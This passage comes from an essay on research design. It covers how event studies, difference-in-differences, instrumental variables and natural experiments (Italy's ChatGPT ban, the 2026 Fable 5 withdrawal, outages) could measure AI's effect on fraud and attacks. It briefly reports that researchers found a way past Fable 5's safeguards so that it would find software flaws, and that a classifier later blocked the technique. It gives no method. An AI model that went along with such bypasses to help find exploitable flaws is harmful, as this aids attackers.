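An event study replaces the single δ with a separate one for each period before and after the change:

ln Y = α(group) + γ(period) + Σ δ(k)·D(k) + error.

D(k) is 1 when a group is k periods from gaining access, with k negative before access. The period just before the change, k = −1, usually serves as the benchmark, so its δ is zero by definition. Researchers plot the other δ estimates with their confidence intervals. If the groups were moving in parallel, the points before the change should lie near zero. They do in the plot from Bian and colleagues, where the decline starts within two months of Apple's change and grows over the following year.

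### What flat earlier trends prove

Flat points before the event are reassuring, but parallel trends is an assumption about what would have happened afterwards without the event, which nobody can observe. Another event at the same time may affect the groups differently. Apple changed its rule during the pandemic, when government relief payments were attracting fraud, and iPhone owners tend to be richer than Android owners. Bian and colleagues moved the date of the event to April and December 2020, when large relief payments began, and found no similar decline. They also let complaints change differently after April 2021 in zip codes with different ages, incomes, education and unemployment, which cut the estimate by up to half. They think the extra variables absorbed some real variation in exposure, which is plausible, but differences between residents could also explain part of the original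 6.1 percent.

Flat earlier trends are also weaker evidence when they are estimated imprecisely. *The impact of the online marketplace on fraud* (Antonoudi, Seay and colleagues, 2025) studied the spread of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, across American metropolitan areas from 1995 to 2006. Its main result is that the site's arrival was associated with 11 to 23 percent fewer fraud arrests per person, even though the site might have given fraudsters new victims.

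Those two figures come from regressions that give large cities more weight. Without the weights, the declines are 7 and 10 percent. The higher figure in each pair covers only areas where at least 90 percent of police agencies reported their arrests. The table marks the 10 percent decline as highly significant but gives a standard error larger than the estimate, so the significance marking or the standard error, or both, must be wrong.

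In Antonoudi and colleagues' table, the unweighted regression for all areas has coefficients of −0.80 and −0.72 arrests per 10,000 people for five and four years before Craigslist arrived. Both are statistically significant, although the researchers report no significant differences before entry. The estimated effect of Craigslist in the same sample is −0.71, so differences as large as the supposed effect appear years before the site could have caused them.

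The weighted regression has no significant coefficients before entry, but this is weak evidence of parallel trends. The standard errors for those years run from 0.57 to 0.89, so a gap between the groups would have to exceed about 1.1 to 1.7 arrests to be significant. The estimated effect is 1.13 arrests, so a difference in trends large enough to produce the whole effect could easily have gone undetected.

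### When access arrives at different times

Craigslist opened in San Francisco in 1995, in New York and Boston in 2000, and in smaller cities later. With staggered adoption like this, one local event is unlikely to explain changes in many places on different dates. But the ordinary regression, with one α for each place, one γ for each period and a single δ, can misestimate the effect when the effect grows over time.

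Suppose two cities would each have 100 frauds a year without language model access. City A gets access in year 2 and city B in year 3. Access adds 10 frauds in its first year and 30 in its second.

| Frauds | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A (access from year 2) | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| City B (access from year 3) | 100 | 100 | 110 |

From year 1 to year 2, A gains 10 frauds and B gains none, so difference-in-differences correctly gives 10. From year 2 to year 3, B gains 10 and A gains 20, so if we use A as the comparison group for B, the effect of access appears to be −10. The ordinary regression on counts averages the two comparisons and gives zero, although access increased fraud in both cities from the day it arrived.

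Mihet et al. (2024), who study firms under American data breach laws, call the use of already treated groups as controls a "forbidden comparison", following the econometrician Andrew Goodman-Bacon. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid it by estimating a separate effect for each set of places that gained access on the same date, in each later period. For places that gained access in period g, the effect in period t is

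(their change from g − 1 to t) − (the change from g − 1 to t in places still without access).

The researcher then averages these effects with weights chosen in advance. In the example, this gives 10 for city A in year 2. It gives no estimate for year 3, because every city has access by then. Antonoudi and colleagues say they also found a decline in fraud arrests with this method, but they do not print the results.

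The shortage of places without access seriously limits this method for language models. Chatbots reached most countries within days of each other, and the groups that waited longer have mostly caught up. The method can estimate the effect of getting a model a few months before others, but not the effect of several years of access once everyone has it.

Sometimes no single place resembles the one whose access changed. Synthetic control builds a substitute from a weighted average of untreated places, such as 60 percent of one country and 40 percent of another. Researchers choose weights that make the average closely follow the treated place before the change. The gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. To see whether that gap is unusual, researchers repeat the calculation for each untreated place as if its access had changed. The method needs a long record from before the change,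 because with six months of data and twenty candidate places, some mixture will fit well by luck.

Several studies of legitimate use have applied these methods. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) combined synthetic control with difference-in-differences to study activity on GitHub, where programmers share code. The petition site Change.org introduced an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before introducing it in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the comparison group and checked the result with synthetic control. It found that the tool changed how petitions were written but not how they fared. The same could be true of scam emails, so a study of fraud needs to measure losses as well as the wording of messages.

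### Few countries, many rows of data

Change.org's rollout also poses a statistical problem because access differed between only four countries, however many petitions people wrote. An election or a news story in Australia would affect all the Australian petitions together, so they do not provide thousands of independent checks on what would have happened there anyway.

The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by country, which allows observations within a country to move together. Clustering is reliable only with many clusters, often at least several dozen. Bian and colleagues could cluster by US state. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal around Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. It clusters by developer, which allows for each person's habits but treats a shock that hits every Italian developer as thousands of separate shocks.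 Its standard errors may therefore be much too small.

A permutation test can't provide strong evidence with only four countries. It compares Australia's result with the results we would get by treating each of the other three as the country that waited. Even if Australia's result is the most extreme of the four, the p-value is 1/4. With one treated country and nine untreated ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, so the result could not pass the usual 5 percent threshold however large the effect.

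### What earlier studies did about reporting

Antonoudi and colleagues dealt with one source of reporting bias by controlling for the number of police agencies that submitted data, but they could not tell how often a fraud led to an arrest. Their outcome also includes bad cheques, welfare fraud and driving away from a petrol station without paying, most of which have little to do with classified adverts.

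The negative estimate is therefore ambiguous. Craigslist may have deterred fraud by leaving a digital trail, as the researchers suggest, or moved it online, where the police were less likely to catch anyone. For example, if frauds rose by 11 percent while the share that led to an arrest fell by 20 percent, arrests would fall by about 11 percent. To guard against data errors, the researchers also removed 377 yearly observations in which an area had unusually many fraud arrests. If Craigslist had caused a surge of fraud somewhere, this could have removed the evidence.

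Bian and colleagues used victims' complaints, which don't depend on an arrest. Some communities complain less than others after the same fraud, so the researchers reweighted the complaints using an earlier estimate of who complains. The estimated decline grew slightly, from 6.1 to 6.9 percent. Reweighting corrects for fixed differences between places, which the regression already largely removes. It would not correct the estimate if Apple's change had altered people's willingness to complain, and the researchers say they assume it did not.

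Two other checks are more persuasive. First, complaints that depend on stolen personal data fell, while those about mortgages and student loans hardly changed. A general fall in complaining would have reduced both. Second, Bian and colleagues examined a loss of privacy protection. In 2017, Congress repealed privacy rules for internet providers before the rules had taken full effect. Complaints then rose by 3.9 to 5.7 percent for each standard deviation of local exposure to providers that collected many kinds of data. To explain both results, a confounder would have to reduce complaints where protection grew and increase them where it shrank.

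The size of the effect still depends heavily on which records are used. In the Federal Trade Commission's much broader database of fraud and consumer complaints, a 10-point higher iPhone share was associated with only 1.1 percent fewer complaints. Bian and colleagues use a figure of this size to estimate that Apple's change saved consumers about $274 million a year. Their calculation multiplies by 83 percent, the share of iPhone users who refused tracking, although the regression already averages over users who accepted and users who refused. Without that step, the estimate would be $330 million. More importantly, the calculation assumes that fraudsters did not turn to Android users instead.

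*Broadband Internet* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2013), a study of Norway, examines reporting most closely. It uses a public programme that extended broadband coverage gradually between 2000 and 2008 because funding was limited. It estimates the effect of internet use, not just its availability, by dividing the rollout's effect on crime by its effect on use. For example, if coverage raised internet use by 10 percentage points and recorded rapes by 1.4 per 100,000 people, the estimated effect would be 0.14 recorded rapes per 100,000 people for each percentage point of use. The rollout's effect on use is called the first stage. A study of language models would need a first stage too, because an access rule can't be used to estimate the models' effect on crime if it doesn't change how many offenders use them.

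Internet use was associated with a substantial increase in reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes. Bhuller and colleagues considered whether the internet led victims to report more, made it easier for offenders and victims to meet, or made some people more likely to offend. They found no sign in data on individual reporting behaviour, investigations and court outcomes that reporting drove the result. The evidence on reporting behaviour matters more than the rise in convictions, because better reporting would also produce more convictions.

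Multiplying such an estimate by the total change in exposure also helps show whether it is plausible. An early version of the Norwegian paper estimated 0.14 more rapes per 100,000 people for each percentage point of internet use. A post on the political science site Good Authority noted that internet use had grown by about 50 points, which would imply that the internet caused 7 rapes per 100,000, almost half of the recorded total of about 15. That is possible, but such a large share is a reason to check which places produced it, and the post called for a simple scatterplot.

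In *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder*, Nolte studied the spread of broadband in Germany and found no effect on rape. The internet seemed to replace some child sex abuse offences, whereas the Norwegian working paper had found an increase. The results may differ because the countries' laws, records and internet users differ, or because one of the designs failed. Either way, a researcher who finds that language models increased fraud by some percentage in one country should be cautious about applying that percentage to another.

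### Offenders in one place and victims in another

Researchers studying local broadband can treat a town as one unit, since many offenders live near their victims. In online fraud, the relevant access is the offender's, but the report comes from the victim. Duncan Okindo, for example, worked on the border of Myanmar and Thailand and wrote to estate agents in the United States. A researcher could infer little about when he could use ChatGPT from the date Americans gained access to it.

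Suppose scammers in one country commit 40 percent of the frauds against Americans and 30 percent of those against Canadians. A chatbot becomes available there and increases the number of frauds they commit by 20 percent. Fraud then rises by 8 percent in the United States and 6 percent in Canada, so a researcher who uses Canada as the comparison group will find a rise of only about 2 percent. To recover the 20 percent, the researcher would need to know where the offenders were, which most victims can't report.

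Offenders also share prompts, as the scam compound managers did, and a group without legal access can buy accounts or messages from a group that has it. Both give the comparison group some of the effect, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Displacement between groups usually pushes it away from zero. If access lets scammers drop 50 targets in one region and pursue 50 in another, total fraud stays the same, but the difference-in-differences estimate shows a gap of 100.

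Gradual adoption also makes an event study harder to interpret. If offenders take two years to learn what a model is good for, the estimates will drift slowly away from zero, much as they would if the two groups had begun to diverge for an unrelated reason. As with an interrupted time series, measuring offenders' use would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Possible comparison groups

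One design compares offenders in countries where OpenAI offers ChatGPT with those in countries where it does not, such as China, Russia and Iran. This fails if people get around the restriction, as scientists did. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a program to recognize text that ChatGPT had polished and applied it to the abstracts of scientific preprints. By August 2023, about 12.6 percent showed signs of ChatGPT use, and the share was higher in countries without legal access. The gap appeared before a major Chinese chatbot opened to the general public. More than 80 percent of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the finding is largely about Chinese scientists, who have strong reasons to want help with English.

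Fraudsters have similar reasons and are less concerned about violating terms of service. The first stage could therefore be zero or negative, in which case we would learn nothing about models from the comparison. The restricted countries also had their own shocks. The security company Proofpoint dates a sharp rise in malicious email to about February 2022, when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

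Researchers can also compare offences that depend on text or code with offences that do not, within the same country. They then don't need to locate offenders, and the comparison cancels out anything that affects all crime in the country. Bian and colleagues similarly compared complaints that depended on personal data with complaints that did not. Like the cheque-theft control discussed earlier, this design fails if offenders switch from one type of offence to the other, or if victims become more willing to report only one of them. It also becomes harder to use as models improve. An offence that seemed unaffected by chatbots in 2022 because it required a telephone call may not be a good control now that models can speak.

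A third option is to compare victims who speak different languages. If scammers wrote English well before 2022 but wrote Japanese badly, language models should have helped them more with Japanese. In The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, Ryan Kalember of Proofpoint said that phishing in Japan had long been rare because hackers could not write the language or match the culture, and that language models had removed this barrier. According to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025), Proofpoint counted a record 770 million scam emails worldwide in May 2025. It analysed the 240 million that contained sender data and found that 81.4 percent targeted Japanese speakers.

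The timing fits less well, because worldwide volume stayed between 100 and 200 million emails a month until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and then jumped above 500 million. Within Japan, phishing reports were rising long before chatbots. *フィッシングの現状と対策の最新動向（2025年版）* (Hiratsuka, 2025), a presentation from the organization that receives Japan's phishing reports, dates the surge to about 2018 and attributes it to mass mailing, the move to online shopping during the pandemic, and spam defences weaker than those in Europe and America. Phishers also had a new target in 2025, when they began taking over accounts at Japanese stockbrokers to manipulate share prices, and many brokers did not yet require a second login step.

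In Proofpoint's data, most of the emails aimed at Japan came from a single Chinese-language phishing kit, and their number fell sharply during the Lunar New Year holiday. A few groups that use the same kit and observe the same holiday may have sent most of the emails. Hundreds of millions of emails could then reflect only a handful of decisions about whom to attack, which would be a problem for statistical analysis.

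### A study plan for the language design

A better version of the language comparison would use many languages and measure the old language barrier directly. The researcher would collect phishing emails from before November 30, 2022 in perhaps 30 languages, mix them with genuine business emails, and ask native speakers to rate how natural each one sounds. The 15 languages with the widest gap in ratings between phishing and genuine emails would form the exposed group. The ratings must use only emails from before that date, because later ones would already reflect the models' effect.

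Monthly counts could come from an email security company, restricted to mailboxes that it protected throughout the period, so that new customers do not look like new attacks. Near-identical messages should count as one campaign. The main regression would be

ln E(Y) = α(language) + γ(month) + δ·(exposed × after),

where E(Y) is the expected number of campaigns. "Exposed" is 1 for languages that scammers used to write badly, and "after" is 1 from December 2022. The effect e^δ − 1 is relative. If models raised phishing by 50 percent in the exposed languages and by 20 percent in the others, the study would find 1.50/1.20 − 1 = 25 percent. It would measure what models added by removing a language barrier, and miss whatever they added everywhere.

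A researcher also needs to measure the first stage, which is the effect of exposure on the share of emails written by models. Hao and colleagues calibrated detectors of model-written text on emails from before ChatGPT, and a researcher could do the same for each language. If model-written emails did not become more common in the exposed languages than in the others, a rise in phishing there would need another explanation.

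A study of phishing needs to measure losses as well as count emails, because the two can move in different directions. In Japan, reports of phishing reached a record in 2025. Yet in Hiratsuka's figures, unauthorized bank transfers fell from 5,578 cases in 2023 to 4,369 in 2024, with losses almost unchanged at about 8.7 billion yen. Card fraud rose by 21 percent in the first half of 2025, to 31.5 billion yen, and criminals made about 711 billion yen of unauthorized trades in hijacked brokerage accounts over ten months. The brokerage figure is the sum of purchases and sales, not a loss. A study that used only bank transfers would miss the shift to brokerage accounts, and one that used only emails could count failed attempts as harm.

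Public counts of phishing need care because they can leave out some reports. The monthly total published by Japan's anti-phishing council fell 68 percent, from 224,693 reports in September 2025 to 72,370 in June 2026, according to emailexpert's *Japan's anti-phishing council ties June surge to hijacked ISP mailboxes* (2026). These totals exclude some reports, including those about messages that a spam filter had already caught, so better filters could reduce the published count without any change in what phishers send. Hiratsuka notes that with the excluded reports, the total for October 2025 was about 290,000 and had not fallen. The council also publishes the web addresses of phishing sites, after a delay of at least three months, which would allow a check independent of the monthly totals.

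The researcher should register the plan before looking at the outcomes, as the Change.org study did, and include several checks:

- An event study should show no gap opening between the two groups of languages from 2019 to November 2022. Japan's long rise suggests that this test could fail.
- False release dates in 2020 and 2021 should produce no effect.
- The result should survive leaving out each language in turn, above all Japanese.
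- Attacks that need no prose, such as automated password guessing, should not rise faster in the countries where people speak the exposed languages.

The regression could also use password attacks as a third difference. The estimate would then be how much more phishing grew than password guessing in the exposed languages, minus the same quantity in the other languages. This would remove the effect of any national change that multiplied both kinds of attack by the same factor, such as more people going online.

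A rough power calculation shows what such a study could detect. To avoid treating neighbouring months as independent, we can reduce each language to one number, the change in its average log volume from the years before the release to the years after. Suppose that these changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 across languages for reasons unrelated to models, which means that it is quite normal for phishing in one language to grow 65 percent more than the average. With 15 languages in each group, the standard error of the difference is

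0.5 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.18.

For an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.51 on the log scale, or a 67 percent increase. Collecting more emails would not help, because the noise comes from differences between languages. If Japanese were the only exposed language and the other 15 formed the comparison group, the study could reliably detect only an increase of more than fourfold.

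Many plausible effects are much smaller. If models wrote 51 percent of spam, as Hao and colleagues estimated, and made each message 20 percent more effective, successful spam would rise by about 10 percent. Detecting that increase would take about 430 languages in each group. A study is unlikely to have that many, so the researcher would have to reduce the noise instead. If the third difference cut the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.2, 30 languages in total would be enough to detect an increase of about 23 percent.

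## Natural experiments from bans, withdrawals and outages

A sudden change in access can allow a sharper comparison than one between languages. If a regulator bans a chatbot over privacy, or a data centre fails, some people lose access on a known date for reasons unrelated to crime. Researchers call such a change a natural experiment.

An access change must meet four conditions to be useful for estimating harm. Its timing must be unrelated to the trend in harm. If a government bans a chatbot because fraud is surging, fraud may well fall afterwards even if the ban has no effect, because most surges end on their own. The change must also noticeably raise or lower offenders' use of models, the first stage that the Norwegian broadband study measured for the internet. Nothing else that affects harm should change at the same time, and the harm must respond before the access change is reversed.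 A two-day ban could reduce the phishing emails criminals send, but probably not the investment frauds victims report that month.

These conditions are hard to meet together. Offenders can't prepare for a sudden outage, but it usually ends before most kinds of harm could change. A long ban leaves enough time for harm to change, but also for offenders to find a way around the ban.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

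The best-studied case is Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. On March 31, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train the chatbot. OpenAI disabled access in Italy and restored it on April 28, after addressing the authority's concerns. Because the dispute was about privacy, the ban's timing was unrelated to crime or to how much work Italian programmers were doing, which economists later studied.

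Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 Italian users of the code-sharing site GitHub with 6,400 users in Austria and France. Their preferred measure of output was whether a user published a release, a version of a program ready for others to install. They used difference-in-differences to compare the Monday and Tuesday before Italy's ChatGPT ban with the Monday and Tuesday after it. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of a release on a given day averaged 2.4 percent, and the ban cut it by 1.2 percentage points, or about half. Over the next three working days, the estimated drop was 0.3 points and not statistically significant.

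They described this as a 50 percent fall in output that lasted two working days, but the evidence is weak. About 960 of the Italians listed an organization, and at the average rate they would have published about 46 releases in two days, so a 50 percent fall amounts to roughly 23 missing releases. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did releases by users who listed no organization.

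In a larger paper that replaced this one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) analysed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and counted several kinds of work on code. They found no significant overall effect on output, but output rose among people with newer GitHub accounts during the first week of the ban. On an average day about 23 percent of these users did some productive work, and the ban increased that share by about 2 percentage points. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have slowed beginners down with faulty code they couldn't easily correct, or may have distracted them.

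*Beyond Code* found nearly the opposite. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and estimated that the ban reduced output by 6.4 percent overall and by 15.2 percent among the least experienced quarter. Both studies could be right, because Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at whether people did any work on each of four days, while *Beyond Code* counted how much they did over four weeks.

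The 6.4 percent figure may be too large. The study's weekly coefficients imply that Italian output had already fallen by about 5 percent, relative to the comparison group, between the first and second halves of the eight weeks before the ban. It fell another 4 percent during the ban. The individual coefficients for the weeks before the ban are not statistically significant, but a gradual decline could explain part of the result. It would not explain why output recovered by about 6 percent after OpenAI restored access.

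### How people got around the ban

Many Italians apparently looked for ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy's Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, with those of a synthetic control built from other EU countries. Google's index of VPN searches, which runs from 0 to 100, was 52 points above the synthetic control on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. The number of Italians who reached Tor, a network that conceals a user's internet address, through bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 10 percent. Ordinary Tor use barely changed.

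These figures cover all internet users, not just programmers, and searching for a VPN doesn't mean someone used one. But they suggest that interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day of the ban, which casts doubt on a check in *Beyond Code*. That check re-estimated the effect using only the ban's first week, on the assumption that few people had adopted VPNs by then.

The studies also differ on which alternatives Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, whereas *Beyond Code* dates Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024. Both report that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working. To look for switching to Copilot, *Beyond Code* compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2 percent in the supported languages and by 8.5 percent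 in the others. Some switching would produce this pattern, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

Offenders were probably better prepared than programmers to get around the ban. Many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, while fraudsters who hide their location every day may already have one running. Suppose 30 percent of offenders in Italy used ChatGPT, all of them lost access for two working days, and nine in ten then regained it. Use would fall by 30 percentage points for two days and by 3 points for the other 18 working days, an average of 5.7 points.

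The ban also did not affect offenders abroad. If offenders in Italy commit a tenth of the fraud against Italians, the fall in offenders' ChatGPT use, averaged over all that fraud, shrinks to about 0.6 percentage points. Finding no change in Italian fraud that April would therefore be almost no evidence about whether ChatGPT contributes to fraud.

### Dividing the change in harm by the change in use

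When a restriction stops only some offenders, a researcher can scale up the result. The restriction then serves as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes offenders' use of models and affects harm only through that use. The estimate is a ratio:

effect of full use = change in harm / change in the share of offenders who use models.

Suppose a ban reduces the share of offenders who use models by 3 percentage points, and fraud falls by 0.3 percent. Dividing 0.3 percent by 0.03 gives 10 percent, so going from no offenders using models to all of them doing so would increase fraud by about 10 percent.

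The division also multiplies any error. If the fraud figure is wrong by 1 percentage point, the estimate is wrong by 1 ÷ 0.03, or 33 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from −23 to +43 percent. Few fraud records are accurate to within 1 percent over a few weeks. Use may also be measured badly. If it might have fallen by anywhere from 1 to 5 points, the same 0.3 percent fall in fraud implies an effect of between 6 and 30 percent. This is why economists are wary of first stages (here, the estimated fall in use) that are not clearly different from zero.

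A larger sample reduces these errors but does not help if the ban affects fraud in some other way. Potential victims also lose the chatbot, and some of them would have used it to check a suspicious message. Suppose this increases fraud by 0.5 percent while offenders' loss of access reduces it by 0.3 percent. Fraud then rises by 0.2 percent while offenders' use falls by 3 percentage points, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that their use reduces fraud by about 7 percent.

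Even a perfect estimate covers only the offenders whom the restriction stops from using a model. Suppose that 1,000 offenders commit equal amounts of fraud and that 400 of them use a model. A ban stops 30 of the 400 from using one, and the other 370 get around the ban. If total fraud falls by 0.3 percent, those 30 must be committing 10 percent less. The same data are consistent with any degree of dependence on models among the other 370. If they depend on models as much as the 30 do, models account for 4 percent of all fraud. If they would commit 30 percent less fraud without a model, the share is about 11 percent, and if they would commit just as much without one, it is only 0.3 percent.

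Statisticians call the 30 offenders compliers and the result a local average treatment effect. People who give up when blocked are probably less skilled or less committed than people who don't. They may depend more on a model for each fraud, yet do much less harm in total. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm all model access causes, but it may be exactly what a policymaker considering a similar ban wants, since that ban would affect the same kind of people.

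### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, users lost access to two models and could not regain it with a VPN. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted cyberdefence partners. On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some American organizations after the government approved this on June 26, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

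The timing was probably unrelated to the trend in attacks. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find software flaws. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no harm from such a bypass.

A study of harm could look for attacks that rise after June 9, fall after June 12 and rise again after July 1. This on-off-on pattern would be more convincing than a single change, because another cause would have to start and stop on the same dates. No country could serve as a comparison group, since the models disappeared everywhere. Researchers could instead compare attacks that exploit software flaws with attacks that need little new code, such as automated password guessing, and check the result against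 the same weeks in earlier years. Sensors like those in the study of booters could provide daily counts.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the withdrawal to study legitimate programming. Claude's coding tool can add a line to a programmer's work naming the model that helped, so Hua could measure the first stage directly. The study compared 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used the older Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Among the Fable 5 users, the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) naming Fable 5 fell from 82.3 percent to 0.9 percent during the withdrawal, while about three quarters named Opus 4.8 instead. After Fable 5 came back, only 26.9 percent named it.

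Access to Fable 5 increased the share of pull requests that projects accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. To estimate the effect on a pull request that used Fable 5, we can divide by the first stage, which is how much access changed use. Fable 5's average share was about 54 points higher in the two periods when it was available than during the withdrawal. Dividing by 0.54 gives roughly Hua's figure of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The interval is nearly twice as wide even though this first stage is very strong. If use had changed by only 3 points, the same division would have given an interval from −47 to +143.

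Hua's study also compares the weeks before Fable 5's release with the weeks of the withdrawal. Nobody could use the model in either period, so the difference should be zero. It was −2.6 points, which is not statistically significant but is larger than the estimated effect of access. The outcome also had little room to improve, since projects already accepted more than 90 percent of these pull requests and, in a sample of 2,019, their authors merged 95 percent themselves.

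### Why the withdrawal would say little about harm

Offenders had only three days to start using Fable 5 before it became unavailable. A criminal group that had spent months building its work around a model might struggle without it, but few groups could have come to depend on Fable 5 by June 12.

They also had close substitutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company's other models remained available. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and it covers only the tasks in one report. But others also found that cheaper models could come close to Fable 5's general performance. In a test described in *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, a panel of three such models scored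 64.7 percent, against 65.3 percent for Fable 5.

A study of the withdrawal would therefore estimate only the difference in harm between Fable 5 and the next-best model, not the total harm that language models cause.

The effect would also be hard to detect in 19 days. Suppose attackers who had adopted Fable 5 carried out 5 percent of all attacks, and their attacks fell by 10 percent when they switched to Opus 4.8. Total attacks would fall by 0.5 percent. If the weekly count normally varies by 10 percent around its expected level, its average over 2.7 weeks has a standard error of about 6 percent, even if the researcher knows the expected level exactly. The study would then probably detect a fall only if it were 17 percent or more.

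Some of the harm would appear in the records only much later. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, noted press reports on June 19 that hackers had breached Belgium's civilian intelligence service between May 2025 and the spring of 2026. A researcher who dated this breach by its publication would place it in the middle of the withdrawal, although it began more than a year earlier. CERT-EU's brief also describes an operation that made more than 3 billion login attempts on firewalls and databases. One campaign of that size could easily hide the effect of withdrawing a model on the total count of attacks.

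Other things changed in the same weeks. Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, during the withdrawal. On June 26, OpenAI said it would restrict its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the government. Defenders also lost tools. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reported that dozens of security experts had signed a letter urging the government to lift the ban. If defenders did less without Fable 5 and Mythos 5, successful attacks could have risen even though attackers had lost a tool too.

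The withdrawal may itself have attracted fraudsters. *Fable, Claude, and Mythos Ban*, by the security company BforeAI, counted 117 suspicious web domains that imitated Anthropic's brands between May 1 and June 21, with registrations accelerating just before and after the ban. Some buyers may have been speculators with no plan to defraud anyone, and publicity around the June 9 release could explain part of the increase. Still, a fake site offering access to a banned model is a plausible scam, and it would increase fraud during the ban without any change in how models help criminals. A search in December 2026 found nothing closer to an analysis of attack data for these weeks, but BforeAI's count does not estimate the effect of losing the models.

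Access on July 1 also differed from access on June 11. Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Users on several subscription plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, and then had to pay for it separately. If attacks did not rise again in July, the new safeguards and the price might be the reason. This would weaken the on-off-on comparison, which depends on the model being the same in both periods of access.

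### Outages

Outages are much shorter than bans, but they happen repeatedly, so one coincidence is less likely to explain the result. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, used ChatGPT outages to study 113 students in two Dutch programming courses in 2023. They could not see who used ChatGPT, so they had ChatGPT solve each homework question 50 times and measured how closely each student's answer resembled the nearest of the 50. Students had three days for each assignment, and an outage during those days made ChatGPT harder to use for reasons unrelated to their ability. The study found that relying on ChatGPT for solutions reduced learning over the long term.

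A study of fraud could copy this design by counting phishing emails hour by hour for each outage and comparing the counts with the same hours in other weeks. The detectors Hao and colleagues calibrated could supply the first stage, because the share of model-written emails should fall if offenders depend on the service that failed. If it doesn't fall, they may be using other models or sending messages they prepared earlier.

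Suppose a study covers 40 outages, and email volume during each one typically differs from its expected level by 30 percent for unrelated reasons. The standard error of the average difference is 30/√40, or about 5 percent, so the study could reliably detect a fall of about 13 percent. Waiting for more outages would improve precision, but offenders may learn to keep a second chatbot ready in the meantime.

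A drop in scam emails during a ChatGPT outage might not reduce harm, because a scammer who loses access for three hours can write to the same victims that evening. The email count should therefore cover both the outage and the days after it. Even then, a short outage does not show what would happen to a scam operation that had to train workers and write scripts without a chatbot for a year.

Some outages also affect much more than chatbots. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers, mentions the November 2025 failure of the internet company Cloudflare, which disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide. Fraud might fall on such a day because victims cannot reach a payment site. Outages caused by heavy demand pose a different problem because they tend to occur at busy times, when criminals may be busy too. The most useful outages are failures inside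 one AI company at times unrelated to demand.

### Regional launches and open-weight releases

Companies often launch a model in some countries before others. Fraud trends probably didn't cause the delays to Bard and Claude in Europe, so if regulation did, the delays could serve as natural experiments. But Europeans could already use ChatGPT when Bard and Claude arrived, so the launches may have changed which chatbot offenders used more than whether they used one. Long-standing restrictions are even less useful, because they have no date when access changed. People also get around them, as Bao and colleagues found.

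When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can keep a copy, so withdrawing the model later can't serve as a second test of its effects. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares this with American export controls on strong encryption, which the government largely dismantled by 2000 after the methods spread through academic papers and open-source software. According to the paper, the usual lesson is that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy at almost no cost.

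A researcher who studies an open-weight release can therefore only compare outcomes before and after it, which has all the problems of the studies of ChatGPT's release. Adoption is also likely to be gradual, since some users need time to obtain hardware and others wait for someone to build a convenient tool. Download counts are a poor first-stage measure of use because they don't distinguish criminals from hobbyists, and one download can supply any number of users.

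### Access changes inside AI companies

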